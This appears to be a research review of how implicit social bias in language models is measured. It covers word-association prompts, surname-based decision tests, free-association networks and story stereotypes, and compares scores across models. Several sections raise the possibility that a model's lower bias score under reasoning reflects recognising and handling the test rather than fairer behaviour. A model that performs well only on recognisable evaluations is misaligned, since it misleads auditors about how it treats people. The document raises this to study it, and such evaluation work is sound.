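However, Bai and colleagues put the association task and the decision task in a single prompt, so that each decision had its own association score. GPT-4 had therefore already written "Ben" after "management" when it chose who should lead the management workshop. Language models tend to stay consistent with the text before them, and this alone could produce a correlation between associations and decisions. The study also computed WEAT scores from OpenAI's text-embedding models as a stand-in for GPT-4's own vectors.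 These scores correlated with the prompted ones at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes, but predicted the decisions less well. This comparison is uneven, because only the prompted associations were in the text that GPT-4 was continuing when it made its decisions.

Bai and colleagues defend matching the two tasks closely because, in earlier studies of fine-tuned encoders, the test and the application often concerned different biases. That aim is reasonable, but their decision task is almost the association test itself, presented within a story. They acknowledge that this may limit how far the result applies to real decisions.

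GPT-4's decisions also depend on the form of the question. When the prompt described only one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 approved favourable options almost equally often for marginalised people (97%) and for others (93%). The researchers conclude that these absolute decisions are less biased than relative ones. But the gap was still large for unfavourable options, which GPT-4 approved for 85% of marginalised people and 59% of others.

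### Association or compliance

The word list offers no way to answer "neither", so a model that has learned to follow instructions will choose a name for "office" even if it would never connect the word with men on its own. The IAT also makes people sort every word, but it scores how fast they respond, while this test scores the answers themselves.

A tendency to sort words neatly can also inflate a single score. Suppose a model always assigns all the family words to one name and all the career words to the other. Each reply then scores 1 if it follows the stereotype and −1 if it reverses it, however weak the model's preference. If 71% of replies follow the stereotype, the average score is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. A model that assigns each word separately, and follows the stereotype for 71% of them, has the same average. GPT-4's perfect division of pleasant and unpleasant words is therefore good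 evidence of the direction of its association but not of its strength. The spread of scores between replies would help distinguish the two kinds of model.

Word order can encourage sorting. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) quotes an example prompt that lists seven family words, from "home" to "relatives", before any career words, so a model could get the maximum score by switching names once. Bai and colleagues' method requires shuffling the list, which prevents this. Swapping the order of the names cancels any preference for the one that comes first. But the model's earlier choices are still in its context when it makes later ones, so the 14 pairings in one reply are not independent observations.

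Presenting one word at a time avoids this problem. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, did so and also separated refusals from associations. Each trial has one word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the model must choose the pairing that contains the word's category. In other trials the pairings go against the stereotype, so a career word belongs with "Female + Career". Every trial has a correct answer, unlike in the word list test. Cohen and Kincaid first modelled whether the reply was valid, and then, among valid replies, whether it was correct. Their measure is

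ΔP = P(correct | stereotypical pairings) − P(correct | reversed pairings)

The study included 960 trials on three models. Refusals and malformed replies were rare and almost equally common with both kinds of pairing, so they can't explain the results. For gender and careers, ΔP was 0.086 for Claude Sonnet 4 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.173), 0.017 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for GPT-5. For gender and science, only Claude showed a clear effect (0.020).

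Claude's larger effect is about seven extra errors in 80 trials. The differences between models may also come partly from their settings. Cohen and Kincaid used the defaults, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering but Claude Sonnet 4 does not. A capable model can also apply the sorting rule almost perfectly even if its associations are strong, so Cohen and Kincaid treat a null result as no detectable interference, not as proof of neutrality.

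A more direct check is to let the model decline to answer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) did this with Chilean surnames, which carry information about social class in Santiago. In the forced version, eight models had to divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige or types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. When they could instead answer that a surname did not provide enough information, four of the eight declined every time. One of those four, GPT-5.4 Mini, had given elite surnames 40.8 more high-status points than common ones in the forced version. Gemini 3.6 Flash still inferred status for every elite surname and for no common one.

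The forced score evidently reflects some information about the surnames, because a model without any could not separate them so well. But it measures what a model can infer when it has to answer, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash differ completely in whether they would offer that inference without being forced to.

### What reasoning does to the scores

*Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that researchers call these biases implicit partly because the model writes only the pairings. Many recent models, however, reason in writing before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones ran the word association test with and without such reasoning, using 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias in the original study and collecting 50 replies for each.

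| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative, because the GPT comparison uses two different models and Llama reasoned only because the prompt told it to. Switching on reasoning cut Claude's score by more than two-thirds without changing its weights. A prompted score therefore describes a model under particular settings, and an audit run with reasoning off may not reflect the product people use.

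Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near positive or negative words. People "restore" peace and "cause" damage, for example. The models associated such words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is that the models detect a sensitive topic and balance their answers. The results for individual topics fit this explanation. Scores fell most for race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and hardly at all for skin tone and weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people.

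If that explanation is right, a lower score could mean fairer behaviour or only better performance on a recognisable test. Apsel and Jones leave both possibilities open and did not measure decisions.

### Free associations compared with people's

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided the forced choice altogether. They used existing collections of free associations, in which a person or a model responds to a cue word with three words that come to mind. The collections cover about 12,000 cues, with 100 repetitions of each, for people and for versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. The method has three steps:

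1. Build a network that links each cue to its responses, with more weight for more frequent responses. Drop links that occurred only once.
2. Activate a group word, such as "man". At every step, each active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links.
3. After a fixed number of steps, compare the activation of a word like "assertive" with its activation when the process starts from "woman".

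If "man" starts with 100 units and its link to "strong" carries a fifth of the total weight of its links, "strong" receives 10 units in the first step. An association can also travel through intermediate words, which the researcher can inspect.

Abramski and colleagues compared five pairs of gender words on 25 stereotypically female and 25 stereotypically male adjectives. All four word-association networks, one from people and three from models, contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest overall in the network from people. For sexual orientation, people's associations were about equally pleasant for every group, while all three models' associations varied by group. The models' associations with "Muslim" were more positive than people's, which may be a result of training against prejudice.

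This gives the models a human baseline on the same task, which neither WEAT nor the word association prompt does. The baseline is imperfect because a hundred answers from different people vary for reasons that a hundred answers from one model don't. The networks also differ greatly in density, with an average of 26 links per word in the human network and only 8 in Haiku's, and this could explain some of the difference in measured bias. For their comparison of political parties, Abramski and colleagues normalised the activations with a different method that seemed to suit it better. They did not test whether the networks predict what the models do.

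### Short tests and longer texts

People often use chatbots to write something longer than a word or a list. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a short gender test predicts bias in such texts. For the short test, they gave the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They used 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones. The longer tasks used the same occupations:

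- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation
- a persona, or short profile of an imaginary customer, for someone designing a product
- a simple paragraph for a person learning English, with many pronouns

Lum and colleagues computed three measures, each averaged over occupations. For each occupation, let m be the share of texts about men and f the share about women. Neutrality is |m − f|, skew is m − f, and stereotype is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender minus the share that doesn't. If 80% of the stories about engineers are about men and 80% of those about nurses are about women, neutrality is 0.6, skew is 0 and stereotype is 0.6. If 80% of the stories about each occupation are about women, neutrality is 0.6, skew is −0.6 and stereotype is 0.

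The table gives the rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks, across three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the least biased model in the short test was not the least biased in the longer task, although chance alone would produce about one match.

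With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures are also compatible with a fairly strong link. Two further checks make such a link less likely. Within the Llama models, the occupations with the most bias in the short test were not reliably those with the most bias in the longer texts, and ten other wordings of the short test did no better. Still, "accountant is" followed by "he" is unnatural English, and a more natural short test might better predict bias in the longer texts.

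The longer tasks barely predicted each other either. Averaged over the three measures, the correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises. These correlations include GPT-4 and Mixtral, for which Lum and colleagues couldn't run the short test. The short test's flaws therefore can't fully explain why it failed to predict the longer tasks. If a model's gender bias changes from bedtime stories to language exercises, no single score could predict both, whether it came from vectors, probabilities or prompts. Lum and colleagues recommend testing each use separately and warn that their own tasks are only somewhat more realistic than the standard ones.

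### Chilean surnames and consequential decisions

Abdullah X tested whether a model with a stronger association also makes more biased decisions. The test used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare surnames served as a control, because elite surnames are often unusual and a model might react to their rarity alone. Each of the 192 invented profiles had four kinds of relevant evidence. The models scored each profile for university admission, a professional job, a research fellowship or legal aid. The main comparison was between the scores for the same profile with an elite surname and with a common one. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses in total.

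A nonsignificant difference can result from too little data, so Abdullah X set a margin in advance. A model counted as practically unaffected if the data could rule out a difference larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The table gives the difference between elite and common surnames in the forced association test and in the decisions.

| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision (score points) | Decision (standard deviations) | Within the margin |
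|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

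All eight models associated high status significantly more with elite surnames than with rare ones, and seven did so relative to common ones. Five models had decision effects within the margin. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to meet that criterion. Only Llama's decisions showed a nominally significant advantage for elite surnames, and it was small.

Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at r = 0.201 (p = 0.633). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so even a strong link remains possible. Pairing individual elite and common surnames within each model gives 80 data points and a correlation of 0.065. That estimate is more precise, but the data points aren't independent, because the same ten pairs recur in every model.

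The results for single models are more convincing than either correlation. Most of the decision effects are so close to 0 that the differences between models are largely noise, and no measure would correlate well with them. Gemini had the strongest association, yet its decisions differed by only a hundredth of a point, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.32. Anyone who took its association score as a sign of discrimination would have been wrong about these decisions.

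These decisions left little room for a stereotype, however. The profiles contained explicit evidence, and the main prompts specified how much weight to give each part. Gemini's scores followed that rubric almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When Abdullah X removed the weights, no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but the profiles still contained the evidence. The models also scored one profile at a time, a format in which Bai and colleagues had found less bias than in direct comparisons. Planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts were not run because the project had exceeded its budget limit.

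### Where an association might still matter

The case for association tests is strongest when a model has to fill in details itself. With a rubric, a model doesn't need to infer those details from a surname, but it might when asked to write a story or to choose between two people given only their names. Bai and colleagues tested decisions that left such details to the model, so their results and the Chilean ones could both be right.

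Models' open-ended writing does contain stereotypes. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income, and the model made up the rest. They counted an association only if it was statistically significant and the two characteristics occurred together at least twice as often as expected by chance. Of the 784 associations found across all languages together, British volunteers rated 118 as harmful. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten disproportionately made high-income characters Jewish. Every model also produced associations that it rated as harmful when asked.

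Le Jeune and colleagues show that models can answer direct questions carefully and still write stereotyped stories, as defenders of association tests would expect. But they did not run an association test on the same models, so it is unknown whether one would have predicted which stereotypes appear in each model's stories. Such a test would probably miss some biases anyway. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who include two of the researchers behind the word association test, report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they explore different choices. There is no reason to expect a test of associations from the training text to detect those.

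An experiment that varies the evidence could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would give the same models the same names with a full profile, a few lines or nothing else, and measure associations in a separate conversation so that no model could copy its earlier answers. If associations guide decisions when a model has little information, the correlation between the two should rise as the evidence shrinks. If the correlation stays near 0 even with names alone, associations are unrelated to decisions, at least for that kind of decision. The experiment would need either far more than eight models or many stereotypes within each model, since detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 models.

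The same approach would work for stories. A useful association test should predict which of two models more often makes its rich characters Jewish, and predict it better than the models' average tendency to write stereotypes does. Another check is to switch on Claude's reasoning and see what changes. If its association score falls and its decisions based on little evidence also become fairer, the test is measuring something that affects behavior, but if only the score falls, the model has learned to handle the test.
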